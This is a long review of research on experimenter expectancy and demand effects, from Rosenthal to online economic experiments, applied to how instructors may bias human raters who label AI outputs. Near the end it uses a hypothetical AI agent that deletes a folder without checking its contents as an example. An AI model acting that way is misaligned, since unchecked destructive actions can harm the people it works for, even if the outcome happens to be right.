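Among 36 experimenters who received little or no pay and no explicit instruction to bias anyone, those who expected higher ratings tended to get them, with a median correlation of 0.43. Surprisingly, the relationship reversed among 30 who had more incentive or more explicit instructions to bias their subjects, with a median correlation of −0.21. Rosenthal suggests that this second group felt bribed and leaned the other way, out of integrity or a wish for independence. The actor in Bischoff and Frank's experiment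 was also instructed to produce a bias, but influencing an audience is part of an actor's job, so the same resistance seems unlikely.

In these experiments, subjects spoke their ratings and experimenters wrote them down, so an experimenter could mishear or miscopy a rating in the expected direction. Rosenthal checked the recording and arithmetic and found very few errors, although the more biased experimenters made more and larger ones in their own favour. Raters who label on a screen enter their own answers, so an instructor can change a label only by changing what the rater does.

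### The critics and the 345-study summary

Barber and Silver (1968), in *Fact, Fiction, and the Experimenter Bias Effect*, reviewed 31 studies and concluded that 19 didn't demonstrate the effect and 12 gave some evidence for it. They objected to analyses that researchers had chosen after seeing the data. They also argued that the studies hadn't ruled out student experimenters misjudging, misrecording or inventing results. Rosenthal had already partly answered this last point by noting that the cheating he knew of mostly worked against the bias, as when students who believed they had dull rats prodded them to perform. In reply to Barber and Silver, he argued that counting separate verdicts discards information, because many studies that lean the same way can be convincing together even if few are convincing alone.

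Twelve of the 31 studies reached the 5% level, whereas only one or two would be expected to by chance if expectations had no effect. But that calculation assumes that the researchers settled their analyses in advance, which Barber and Silver disputed.

Rosenthal and Rubin (1978) applied the pooling argument in *Interpersonal Expectancy Effects*, a summary of 345 studies. The average effect was about 0.7 SD. Averages by research area ranged from under 0.2 SD for reaction times and laboratory interviews to more than 1.7 SD for animal learning. The average for judgements of people, which include the photo ratings, was about 0.55 SD.

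Under the rough model of choices between two answers, a shift of 0.55 SD turns an even split into 71–29. But many of these experiments compared groups with opposite expectations. If each expectation accounts for half of the gap, one expectation compared with none turns an even split into only about 61–39. That would still be a large effect for a labelling project, and it is probably an overestimate. The researchers met participants in person and often chose material for its ambiguity, and pooling the studies doesn't correct their individual flaws.

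Chow objects that Rosenthal and Fode's students collected photo ratings under only one condition, whereas an experiment compares two. A student whose manner raises every rating by a point distorts the ratings, but the extra point would cancel out if the same student compared two conditions. Chow also notes that the students could earn $2 an hour instead of $1 if their results came out "properly", so they may have biased their subjects knowingly. Rosenthal's evidence on incentives makes this less convincing, since extra inducement went with bias in the opposite direction. Still, nobody had shown that the students' influence was unconscious.

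To test his objection, Chow had 20 psychology students at the University of Wollongong in Australia show 146 first-year students 48 faces to rate, half smiling and half sad. He told the experimenters to expect an overall average rating of +5, 0 or −5, depending on their group. These expectations did not significantly change the overall level of the ratings or the gap between smiling and sad faces, which was 4.06 points in the +5 group, 4.21 in the 0 group and 3.33 in the −5 group. Jacob had reported a failure to replicate much earlier, in *The experimenter bias effect* (1968).

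Chow's distinction matters here because a preference label is also a comparison. But his experiment doesn't test the kind of cue that would shift labels. He told his experimenters what average to expect for all the faces together, and nothing about the difference between smiling and sad ones. A team lead who expects raters to prefer cautious answers expects a difference between those answers and others. To imitate that, Chow would have had to tell some experimenters to expect a wide gap between smiling and sad faces and others to expect a narrow one.

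The lack of an effect on the overall level counts against Rosenthal and Fode, but Chow's procedure gave experimenters' expectations less chance to influence subjects. His experimenters tested subjects in groups with an overhead projector, the subjects wrote their ratings in booklets, and the faces had clear expressions. Chow rejects ambiguity as a defence because textbooks present the expectancy effect as a weakness of all experiments. But ambiguity matters a great deal for understanding when preference labels shift, because a neutral face resembles a close call between two answers, while a smiling face resembles a pair in which one answer is plainly better.

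### What experimenters believe in priming studies

Newer evidence comes from research on priming, the idea that words or images related to a concept can change a person's later behaviour without the person noticing. In an experiment from the 1990s, people walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words related to old age. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) tried to repeat it in *Behavioral Priming*, with 120 participants and infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found that the words had no effect on walking speed.

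Doyen and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 50 participants and ten experimenters. They led half of the experimenters to expect participants who had seen the words to walk slowly, and the other half to expect them to walk fast. This time the words did slow people down, but only when the experimenter expected slowness. In National Geographic's *Primed by expectations*, Doyen says the results "don't completely rule out the possibility of unconscious priming". The experimenter's belief and the words may have worked together. Each of the four combinations of belief and words had only a dozen or so participants, so the pattern is suggestive, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

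The result is hard to explain by compliance alone because the outcome was walking speed. To please the experimenter, participants would have had to guess that their walk down a corridor was of interest, and whether they were expected to walk quickly or slowly. More plausibly, experimenters who expected slow walkers acted more calmly or slowly themselves, and participants matched them. That would be an expectancy effect that doesn't require participants to guess the hypothesis, as Klein and colleagues describe.

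Gilder and Heerey (2018) separated the two influences more cleanly in *The Role of Experimenter Belief in Social Priming*. In their first experiment, neither the participant nor the experimenter knew which prime the participant had received, and the prime had no effect on performance in a mental task. They then independently varied the prime participants received and the prime the experimenter believed they had received. Across four experiments, participants' behaviour changed with the experimenter's belief but not with the actual prime. The belief also changed participants' impressions of the experimenter, which suggests that experimenters had behaved differently towards them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters' Expectations May Shape Priming Results* explains that people can inadvertently communicate expectations through subtle social cues.

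The contact in these experiments was a short conversation before the task. This and Rosenthal's finding about the first photograph make it more plausible that even a short introductory meeting could influence raters. However, none of these experiments followed people for long. Showing twenty photographs for five seconds each takes under two minutes, while a rater may work from the memory of a training call for weeks.

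### Orders, wishes and being watched

Unlike the instructors described so far, who didn't state their wishes or expectations, the experimenter in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments said exactly what he wanted. *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes how the experimenter ordered participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. When he was a few feet away, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest level. In another version, he gave his first instructions in person, then left the room and gave the rest by telephone, and only 9 of 40 continued to the highest level. Some gave weaker shocks than he had ordered while assuring him that they were following the procedure.

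Milgram's participants knew what the experimenter wanted in both versions, so this drop is poor evidence that cues weaken with distance, though people often cite it as such. In the model of de Quidt and colleagues, *E*[*h*], the participant's belief about what the researcher wants, is at its maximum in both versions. The experimenter's absence lowered φ, the weight participants put on pleasing him, and made disobedience easier to hide. Participants also had a strong reason of their own to stop, which a rater choosing between two summaries seldom has.

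For a labelling project, the telephone result therefore mainly suggests that raters who dislike a rule in the specification, or find it tedious, may stop applying it once nobody is watching and still report that they follow it. Gold questions and pay for agreement can replace some of the missing supervision. The result is much less informative about raters who are happy to do what the client wants but have misunderstood it.

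Experiments on giving come closer to testing the effect of being watched without being given orders. In a dictator game, one participant receives money and decides how much to share with a stranger. In *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1994) used a procedure that prevented even the experimenters from learning who had given what. Nearly two thirds of the participants kept everything, compared with about a fifth in earlier versions without this protection. On this evidence, much of what looks like generosity towards a stranger could be a wish to look generous to the experimenter.

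Hoffman and colleagues' procedure differed from earlier ones in more than anonymity, and an elaborate system for hiding choices may itself suggest that selfish choices are expected. *Big experimenter is watching you!* describes a new procedure that changes only the anonymity between experimenter and participant. This change had no significant effect in any of the three widely used games tested, which is better evidence about anonymity than a comparison between differently designed experiments. The result does not show whether a smile or a tone of voice affects choices, since participants can respond to either even when they are sure that nobody will trace their choices.

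Other research on observation doesn't yield a single figure that can be applied to raters. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2014 systematic review of 19 studies by McCambridge and colleagues, who found no single observer effect. That is unsurprising, because people who are watched have a reason to look good, and what looks good depends on the task. A rater on a recorded screen might check facts more carefully, which improves labels under an accuracy rule, or avoid an answer that could seem callous, which may introduce a demand effect.

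### What remains in text, calls and recordings

Text-only instructions rule out the nonverbal cues that Bischoff and Frank's actor used and the expectancy effects that Rosenthal, Doyen, and Gilder and Heerey attribute to an experimenter's behaviour. The client can still reveal its hopes to raters in writing, on purpose or by accident, and separate experiments have measured the effect of written statements of the researcher's hopes. Text can also stress one side of the scale, much as Duncan and Rosenthal's readers did with their voices, for example when a guideline puts "harmless" in bold and "helpful" in ordinary type.

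A live call gives a team lead most of the cues that the experimenters in these studies could convey. Raters can hear the lead's tone even with cameras off, and Fode's results with screened experimenters suggest that tone may be enough to influence answers. With cameras on, raters can also see a nod or a grimace. The lead learns how raters are answering and can respond, so early results can shape the lead's expectations, as they did for Rosenthal's experimenters. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment run by video in which people sort images with the help of AI predictions, a kind of task common on online labour platforms. The experimenter hosted the call, and the paper acknowledges that participants could form beliefs about this authority figure and respond to them as a kind of social pressure. It says the experiment didn't take place in a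 university laboratory because students who take part repeatedly may develop a continuing relationship with the lab. Raters who meet the same team lead every week are in a similar position, although projects differ in how much personal contact they give raters.

In a recorded training video, raters still hear the instructor's voice and see their face, but the instructor can't react to anyone's answers, and raters can't ask whether an emphasis meant anything. The recording also gives every rater the same cue, which makes the cue easier to inspect but more dangerous. Suppose 30 team leads each train an equal share of the raters, and each has an independent leaning for or against long answers that typically shifts their raters' labels by 0.1 SD. Most of those leanings cancel, so the typical shift in the whole dataset is 0.1 divided by the square root of 30, or about 0.02 SD. If one of those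 leads records a video for all the raters instead, the typical shift is 0.1 SD.

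## Experiments with written cues and online participants

Raters can learn from a written guideline what the client hopes to see, even without hearing a tone of voice or seeing a facial expression. De Quidt and colleagues tested how much people's choices change when researchers openly state what they hope to see. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, none of whom met a researcher. The cue was a single sentence added to the instructions.

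### Pushing one group up and another down

Nobody can observe what participants would do if they had no idea of the researcher's wishes, so de Quidt and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for it. In one experiment, participants split a dollar with a stranger. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that they expected people to give more than they normally would, and another that they expected people to give less. The first group gave 38 cents on average and the second gave 32.

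If people generally go along with the researchers' wishes, and the added sentence outweighs any hints in the game itself, then average giving without any demand is between 32 and 38 cents. Under the same assumptions, hidden demand can't have distorted the ordinary version of the game by more than six cents.

When a study compares two conditions, participants might feel pushed to do more in one and less in the other. De Quidt and colleagues had people press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Some earned a bonus of one cent per 100 points and scored about 540 points (0.69 SD) more than those without a bonus. To find the smallest difference compatible with demand, the researchers compared bonus earners nudged to work less with people without a bonus nudged to work more. The reverse pairing gave the largest difference. The range was 0.67 to 0.75 SD with the milder of two wordings and 0.23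 to 1.21 SD with the stronger one, so even then demand couldn't account for the whole effect of the bonus.

De Quidt and colleagues call the milder wording *weak*: "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more" (or less) than they normally would. The phrasing is clumsy because the sentence has to be true for both groups, and the researchers do expect people who read the "more" version to invest more. The *strong* wording is a request: "You will do us a favor if you invest more than you normally would."

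The table shows the gap between the group pushed up and the group pushed down in each of 11 tasks. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and their choices had real consequences.

| What participants decided | Gap with weak wording (SD) | Gap with strong wording (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| How much money to take in a week instead of now | 0.01 | 0.35 |
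| How much to invest at known odds | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| How much to invest at unknown odds | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| How hard to work without a bonus | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| How hard to work for a bonus | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| How many heads to report from ten coin flips, at 10 cents a head | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| How much to give a stranger | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| How much to offer someone who can reject the split | 0.16 | 0.68 |
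| The smallest offer to accept | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| How much to entrust to a partner | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| How much to return to a trusting partner | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.6 |

The 0.13 SD in the paper's abstract is the weak wording's average gap between two groups that the researchers pushed in opposite directions. It is not the distance people move when they learn what a researcher expects. If each sentence accounts for half of the gap, one weak sentence moves people by about 0.065 SD and one strong sentence by about 0.3 SD. Under the rough model of choices between two answers, these shifts turn an even split into about 53–47 and 62–38, respectively.

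Halving the gap between the "more" and "less" groups gives only a rough estimate of each sentence's effect, because the two effects were often unequal. In some tasks, de Quidt and colleagues also had a group that read no added sentence. In the giving task, this group gave 31 cents, compared with 38 cents for the group that read the weak "more" sentence and 32 cents for the group that read the "less" sentence. In the investment task with known odds, only the "less" sentence had a clear effect. Researchers who find no effect from a cue in one direction should therefore test the other direction before calling the cue harmless.

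With the weak wording, the gap was clearly different from zero in only three of the 11 tasks. But the estimates for single tasks are imprecise. For the choice between money now and money in a week, for example, the gap was 0.01 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.20.

The method also assumes that the added sentence is stronger than the hints already present. de Quidt and colleagues couldn't test this directly, so they looked at five earlier giving experiments in which researchers had varied participants' anonymity or, in Sierra Leone, the presence of a white foreigner. These changes reduced giving by about 21% on average. The weak "less" group gave 17% less than the weak "more" group, which they consider encouragingly close. Strictly, though, 21% exceeds the 17% bound. This doesn't refute the method, because people may have reasons of their own to give less when nobody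 can see them. But it does make it doubtful that the weak sentence is stronger than the existing hints in projects where raters meet their instructors.

The strong sentence had a much larger effect on choices, but not on what people said they believed about the study. The researchers asked participants afterwards which result they thought the study was meant to find. The *Online Appendix* to an earlier version of the paper by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth reports that 67% of people who read the weak "return more" sentence thought the researchers wanted high amounts, compared with 8% of those who read the weak "return less" sentence. With the strong wording the figures were closer, at 39% and 22%, yet the gap in what people returned was more than three times as large. These percentages are crude, because participants weren't paid for their answers about beliefs and could pick only "high" or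 "low". Still, across the tasks the two wordings moved beliefs by similar amounts. In the main model of de Quidt and colleagues, the added sentence doesn't change φ, the weight on pleasing the researcher. A stronger sentence works in the model by making people more certain of what the researcher wants, which a question with only two possible answers can't detect. A request for a favour might also make people care more about a wish they had already guessed, but the model allows for this only in an extension.

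### Stakes, attention and the participant pool

Real money made little difference. The gap was 0.07 SD larger with real money than with hypothetical choices for the weak wording and 0.01 SD smaller for the strong wording, and chance could easily explain both differences. If having money at stake made people's views firmer, their real choices should have shifted less than their hypothetical ones. But most of the real stakes were about a dollar, which may be too little to test the idea.

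In the key-pressing task, however, a bonus did reduce the effect of the strong wording, from 0.78 SD to 0.23 SD. People who earned a bonus already had a reason to press fast, and speeding up further takes more effort than speeding up from a slow pace. From these groups, de Quidt and colleagues estimated that pleasing the researchers was worth 0.2 to 0.3 cents per 100 points to participants. At the roughly 1,900 points that bonus earners scored, that is about four to six cents for ten minutes of work. This is a weak motive, but a rater who can't decide between two answers loses nothing by following it.

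Attention also made a difference. The researchers tested attention with a paragraph that seemed to ask about favourite news sites but contained an instruction to tick two particular options. Only about 10% of MTurk workers failed, too few to show whether attentive workers responded more to the cues than inattentive ones. In a panel of nearly 3,000 people chosen to resemble the US population, about 65% failed, and the attentive members responded significantly more to the cues.

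Overall, the panel and the MTurk workers responded almost equally, differing by 0.03 SD. This counts against the common worry that crowdworkers comply because they need good ratings from whoever hires them. Workers who had completed at least 4,000 tasks on the site didn't differ clearly from the rest either. But nobody had told these workers that their rating would depend on giving 40 cents rather than 30, whereas a labelling project may well dismiss raters for the answers they choose.

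Women responded more than men to the strong wording, by about 0.15 SD, and about equally to the weak wording. This result compares the sexes directly. The actor's influence was tested separately in men and women, which can't show whether the sexes differed in their response.

In a further experiment, 999 MTurk workers first decided without any added sentence and then repeated the task with the strong wording. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved the other way. Orne suspected that people who plainly see what the experimenter hopes for may do the opposite, but few did here. De Quidt and colleagues point out that people may want to stay consistent with their first choice, which would make these figures understate compliance.

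### Stated hypotheses and a 25-cent bonus

Political surveys resemble preference labelling more closely than experiments that measure amounts of money, because they ask people for choices and judgements. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them beforehand what the researchers were looking for. In one experiment, respondents read about a country developing nuclear weapons, described in some versions as a democracy, and said whether the United States should attack it. In another, they read about a white supremacist group's planned rally, with or without an emphasis on free speech, and said whether they would allow it.

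In the experiment most like preference labelling, respondents saw two news items side by side, each with a headline and an outlet, and chose which one they would rather read. Some respondents got a hint that the study was about the outlet, while others read the full hypothesis that people favour outlets friendly to their own party. In a later survey, Mummolo and Peterson told one group that they expected people to choose friendly outlets and another that they expected people to choose critical ones, and gave each group a reason.

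If respondents wanted to help the researchers, the outlet should have mattered more in whichever direction the researchers had announced. It didn't, and the other experiments showed no such effect either. The closest thing to an effect was in the first survey, where respondents who knew the news hypothesis confirmed it slightly less than the others did, but this didn't recur in the second.

Many respondents had not taken in the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson later asked them to pick it from a list of six or seven. About a third of those given no extra information chose correctly, and in the first survey the full statement raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points. An average over all respondents therefore dilutes any effect on those who did take it in. If the statement influenced only the people whose guess it changed, and they made up 19% of the group, an overall shift of two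 points, too small to notice in most surveys, would mean a shift of more than ten points among them.

Mummolo and Peterson also tested whether respondents were unwilling or unable to help, by offering some of them a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. Among MTurk workers, the bonus added 14 percentage points to the measured effect of democracy on support for an attack. In an experiment on welfare, the effect of describing a recipient as lazy rather than unlucky rose by five points, which was borderline significant. Respondents recruited through the survey company Qualtrics showed no detectable change with the bonus, and far fewer of them could name the hypothesis afterwards. Across all the experiments with a bonus, the average change was indistinguishable from zero.

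So some MTurk workers could produce the answers the researchers wanted but didn't until they were paid to. This bonus is the closest these experiments come to gold questions and pay for agreement. A labelling project that uses both pays raters to learn and reproduce the client's view, and its raters have passed attention checks. The MTurk result is therefore the better guide to what such raters would do. It doesn't show how well they would guess an unstated wish, because Mummolo and Peterson always told workers the hypothesis when they offered the bonus.

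They tried once to measure what happens when people work out the hypothesis unaided. Respondents who had guessed the purpose of the first experiment in a survey might be the ones who try to confirm the hypothesis in the second. The effects in the second experiment were six points larger among these respondents, with a standard error of four points, so the difference could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, it would inflate a typical effect only from about 18 points to 21.

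### Opposed requests in three populations

In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) at the University of Pittsburgh tested whether a dishonest researcher could use the favour wording to undermine an established finding. They asked for low answers where the finding predicts high ones, and for high answers where it predicts low ones. The participants were 236 undergraduates, 756 MTurk workers and 732 people from Prolific, a site that recruits participants for online research. The request appeared in red on the decision screen, and participants also heard a recording of it.

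In one of the findings, students could give part of $20 to a food bank, which received about $8.60 more when the researchers matched each donation. When Winichakul and colleagues asked for lower donations with matching and higher ones without, the difference fell to $6.20 but remained clear. Another finding was that people demand more to sell a lottery ticket than they would pay to buy it. For a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $10, requests that opposed this pattern cut the gap from $1.29 to $0.93. None of the three findings that predict a difference disappeared or reversed in any of the three populations.

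In the fourth test, participants could move money from an earlier date to a later one and earn interest. Previous research suggested that they would move the same amount whether the earlier date was today or tomorrow. Opposed requests produced a significant difference in both online samples, but not among the students, whose sample was much smaller. When raters on the whole have no preference between two answers, their choice is more like this test than the other three, because a small push decides which answer gets more votes.

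Asking participants for higher answers raised them by 0.10 SD among students, 0.15 SD on MTurk and 0.10 SD on Prolific, compared with a group that read no request. Asking for lower answers reduced them by 0.08 SD on MTurk and 0.10 SD on Prolific, and had no clear effect among students. The total gap between the two requests online was about 0.2 SD, a third of what de Quidt and colleagues found with nearly the same sentence. Winichakul and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller because the pool of MTurk workers had changed by the end of 2020, or because of differences in design or their own quality checks. The phrasing may also have contributed, because Winichakul and colleagues asked participants to take "a higher action", which people have to translate into a bid or a donation, whereas de Quidt and colleagues named the action.

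The students, who responded more weakly, also took part online, in virtual sessions. The comparison is therefore between kinds of participant, and does not show whether people respond differently in a laboratory with a researcher in the room.

Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, found even less evidence of an effect among 2,254 people on Prolific. Participants divided money with someone else, judged a moral dilemma, or went through an exercise designed to change their attitudes towards a group. Those who read the study's hypothesis were more likely to say afterwards that the researchers were testing it, but there was no sign that reading it changed their behaviour, judgements or attitudes.

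If the participants were spread evenly across the three experiments and the two groups in each, each test had a little under an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 SD and less than a 30% chance of detecting one of 0.1 SD. Woodley and colleagues would therefore probably have detected a shift as large as the 0.26 SD increase in giving that the weak "more" sentence produced on MTurk, but they could easily have missed the average effect of a weak sentence.

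### Why the results differ

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants such cues. On average, the cues shifted responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 SD (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). A shift of this size would turn an even split between two answers into about 58–42.

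The average effect doesn't reliably predict the effect in any particular case. True effects had a standard deviation of 0.28 between studies and 0.18 within the same study. Given both, the meta-analysis predicts that a new effect could lie anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89 SD. If effects follow a bell curve with this average and spread, about a quarter of them go against the hypothesis and about a fifth exceed 0.5 SD in its favour. A client who adds a hopeful remark to a guideline therefore can't assume that it will have little effect, or even that it will shift labels in the expected direction.

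Some of the variation comes from whether the cue gives people information, a request or an incentive. Telling participants the hypothesis changed little or nothing for Mummolo and Peterson and for Woodley and colleagues, and produced a modest gap in the experiments of de Quidt and colleagues. Asking for a favour had more effect, and a bonus changed the responses of MTurk workers who had ignored the hypothesis alone. A guideline can contain all three kinds of cue. "Most users like detail" is information, "please lean towards detail" is a request, and a gold question with a detailed answer gives raters an incentive to comply.

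Participants also need to know which response would help. With the cue "return more", they know exactly what to do. A hypothesis about democracies and war is harder to act on, because each respondent reads about only one country and has to work out what people who read the other version will say. In a labelling task both answers are on the screen, so a rater who thinks the client likes detail can see at once which one to pick. But respondents in the news experiment also saw both options on the screen and still didn't follow the researchers' stated expectations, so knowing how to comply is evidently not enough.

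The effect of a cue may also depend on whether people already have a settled view. Many people have one on a white supremacist rally or a military attack, and a researcher's expectation gives them no reason to abandon it. The strong wording had its largest effect on what fraction of a dollar people returned to an anonymous partner, a question on which few have a settled view. In Pittsburgh, the only test that opposed requests could overturn was also the one where people had no preference to begin with. If this explanation is right, cues should have little effect on labels for pairs where one answer contains an obvious error, and much more on labels for pairs of competent answers that differ in style.

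People may also follow an unstated cue, as they did when Fleming and Zizzo had them shred café vouchers or blank slips. The natural choice was to destroy no vouchers, so the 11% of vouchers that participants shredded measures the demand effect without bounds. For comparison, the weak "more" sentence raised giving by seven cents in the dollar. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because Fleming and Zizzo checked that participants understood the task, and those who found the instructions clearest destroyed more if anything. Participants also valued the vouchers, pricing a 50p voucher at 51p on average.

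However, people who thought the cafés would benefit destroyed more, so some of the shredding may have been kindness. The 11% is also imprecise, with only 64 participants. Still, the result raises a doubt about bounding, which assumes that an explicit sentence outweighs whatever the task itself implies. A task may imply a great deal when its only obvious purpose is the one its equipment suggests. Three worked examples that all favour long answers could also be a strong cue in an otherwise vague guideline.

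In their 2026 review, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects, that bounding works well where doubts remain, and that the potential impact of demand is limited. This seems a fair reading for economic experiments, but it transfers less easily to labelling because of the precautions good design requires. Winichakul and colleagues list the usual ones, which include neutral wording that masks the hypothesis, separate groups that each see only one version, and anonymous decisions with money at stake. A client can't mask what it wants from raters hired to apply its standard. The raters also see both answers at once, and the client keeps a record of who chose what.

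### From one decision to months of labelling

Almost every participant in these experiments made a few decisions in one sitting. A null result shows that people who have no history with the researchers don't change a choice much after reading one sentence about it. Raters who have worked for the same client for months do have a history with that client, which could make the same experiment misleading for them.

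After ten weekly hints, the rater's belief that the client likes long answers had risen to 0.97. If a researcher then adds a sentence with a strength of 0.5 saying that the client expects raters to prefer short answers, the formula for combining cues lowers the belief only to about 0.9, and the labels barely change. The researcher might conclude that this rater doesn't care what the client wants, although a wish to please the client may be what decides every close call. Together, the ten weeks of hints are stronger than the sentence meant to outweigh them, which is also why the bounding method fails here.

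A researcher writing on the World Bank's blog objected to the reassuring online results on similar grounds. The payments were trivial, and participants never met the people running the study or expected to deal with them again. People in development programmes may have received life-changing sums, met officials many times, and suspect that their answers affect whether they will receive more. The researcher had found in an earlier evaluation that firms in a business-support programme over-reported their employment to the government. But in a schooling programme that paid cash to families, the control group over-reported school attendance more than the families in the programme did.

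Raters fall somewhere between these cases. Their wages matter to them and their work can end if the client is dissatisfied, but many never meet anyone from the client. Their opinion of the client may also matter. According to *The good-subject effect* (2008), participants tended to confirm a hypothesis they knew about, but the extent depended on their attitude towards the experiment or the experimenter. A ten-minute survey hardly gives participants time to form such an attitude, but a rater who has argued with a team lead about disputed items for three months has one, and it could increase or eliminate their compliance.

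Screening also changes who is left to respond. Most members of the representative panel failed the attention test, and inattention helps to explain why the effects in the Qualtrics surveys were so small. A labelling project removes people who miss instructions and keeps those who agree with the researchers. If it had drawn its raters from the participants who faced the strong request twice, it would probably have kept many of the 65% who complied and lost some of those who ignored the request or did the opposite. The average response to a cue could then be larger among working raters than in any of these samples, even if no individual became more compliant.

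Practice and accurate feedback could instead weaken the effect of cues, but none of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether this would outweigh the accumulated hints.

A shift too small to detect in an experiment can still matter in a dataset. The average weak written cue has an effect of about 0.065 SD, which changes an even split by less than three percentage points. A researcher comparing two groups of 400 people who each make one choice would almost certainly miss it. In a set of 30,000 evenly balanced pairs, the same shift adds nearly 800 labels in favour of the kind of answer raters believe the client prefers.

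## Experiments that change the instructions of rating and labelling tasks

Most participants in the experiments on written cues decided what to do with small sums of money. Researchers have also changed the instructions for tasks closer to a rater's, such as comparing two paths in a game, marking tweets as offensive or writing questions for a dataset. They usually did so to get better labels, so their results mainly show how far instructors can move labels when they try, and only occasionally how they move them by accident.

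### Two ways to compare a pair of paths

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed people pairs of short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid and asked them to choose one path from each pair. In a simple version of the game, each move costs a point, each coin earns a point, and reaching a red marker earns 50 points and ends the game.

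Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the marker and each path is three moves long (these numbers are invented). On path A, the vehicle drives away from the marker and picks up three coins. On path B, it drives straight towards the marker and picks up none. *Partial return* is the sum of the points earned on the path, which is 0 for A and −3 for B, so A is better by this measure. *Regret* is the number of points lost through poor decisions, compared with the best possible play. The best possible total from the start is 45. After path B the vehicle can still reach 45, so its regret is 0. After path A it is eight moves from the marker and can finish with at most 42, so its regret is 3, and B is better by this measure. Similarly, winning a lottery has a higher partial return than losing it, but buying the ticket is a mistake when judged by regret.

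An algorithm that learns from people's choices has to assume that they compare paths in one of these ways. The logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose path B about 5% of the time if they compare partial returns, and about 95% of the time if they compare regrets. If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, it will make the wrong inference from a sensible label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people chose instead of changing the algorithm. They taught everyone the scoring rules first, so that the researchers could calculate what each assumption predicted and check how well the labels fitted it.

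| What the researchers changed | People per condition | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed a score for each path | 39 (partial return), 43 (regret), 42 (control) | Clear | Clear |
| Trained people to calculate the score | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Trained people in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small | Smaller, possibly chance |

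"Clear" here means that chance alone would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time.

Seeing the scores changed people's choices, even though nobody told them to use the scores. They may have found the numbers informative, or they may have assumed that researchers would put a number next to each path only if they wanted people to go by it. Fleming and Zizzo's shredding task leaves a similar doubt. A client can't copy this display, because nobody knows the true score of a chatbot answer, but showing each answer's word count might influence raters in much the same way.

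People learned to calculate the score, studied a detailed example, practised with feedback, and then answered a question reworded to match, so the result combines the effects of training and wording. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then repeated the training with new people and tested them in a different game, in which a spaceship has to reach the earth. People trained on partial return carried it over to the new game, but people trained on regret gave labels no closer to regret than the control group did. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule, and the researchers suspect that they were tired. Regret training also had less room to improve the labels, because people without it already judged paths largely by regret. The regret result suggests that raters may fail to apply a difficult rule to new material even if they learned it properly and want to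 follow it.

Changing only the question had the weakest effect. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved labels slightly towards partial return, a shift that was significant at the 5% level. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced an even smaller shift towards regret, which could be due to chance.

In a follow-up with ten people per condition, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision can end badly. They asked one group a carefully worded question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would take into account where the vehicle ended up, luck included. The labels moved in that direction, but not significantly. The question also had the unintended effect of moving the labels significantly towards regret, which depends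 only on the quality of the decisions.

However, this was one significant result among several comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The tests also compare individual labels, and labels from the same person tend to be similar, so with only nine or ten people per condition, the evidence is weaker than the significance levels suggest.

The reworded questions are specifications, since a client who wants raters to judge decision-making should ask about decision-making. The unexpected shift in the tunnel game is a demand effect only if people were trying to do what they thought the researchers wanted. They may instead have understood the question differently than the researchers intended.

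Even the small shifts seem to have affected what the algorithm learned. In the game without tunnels, labels from the reworded questions more often led to a reward function that produced near-optimal play. Training people on partial return made their labels fit the algorithm's assumption better but gave worse results than not training them, perhaps because partial return may be a poor basis for learning.

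Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between partial return and regret mostly disappears when a rater judges a single chatbot answer, because there is no series of decisions to evaluate. They expect their approach to be more useful for training language models on longer tasks. Suppose an AI agent deletes a folder without checking its contents, and it turns out to be the right folder to delete. A rater asked which agent got the better result may pick this agent, but a rater asked which agent worked more carefully should not.

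For single answers, the wording of the question could matter in other ways. Some raters might choose the polished but wrong answer about boiling water in Denver when asked which answer they like, but the clumsy but correct one when asked which would help the user. The people in the grid game knew exactly how many points everything was worth. Raters who compare texts have no such scoring rules, so they may rely more on the question. The wording may matter less to raters who have answered the same question many times, because they may no longer read it.

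### Facts, norms and dialect

A client can change labels by asking about a fact when it needs a judgement. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people label the same object differently depending on whether the question is factual or normative, meaning whether the object breaks a rule. In one of their examples, a developer can have people describe an outfit's features and then work out whether it breaks a dress code, or ask people directly whether it does. According to Community Jameel's *Algorithms are making important decisions. What could possibly go wrong?*, models trained on the descriptions found more violations than models trained on people's judgements.

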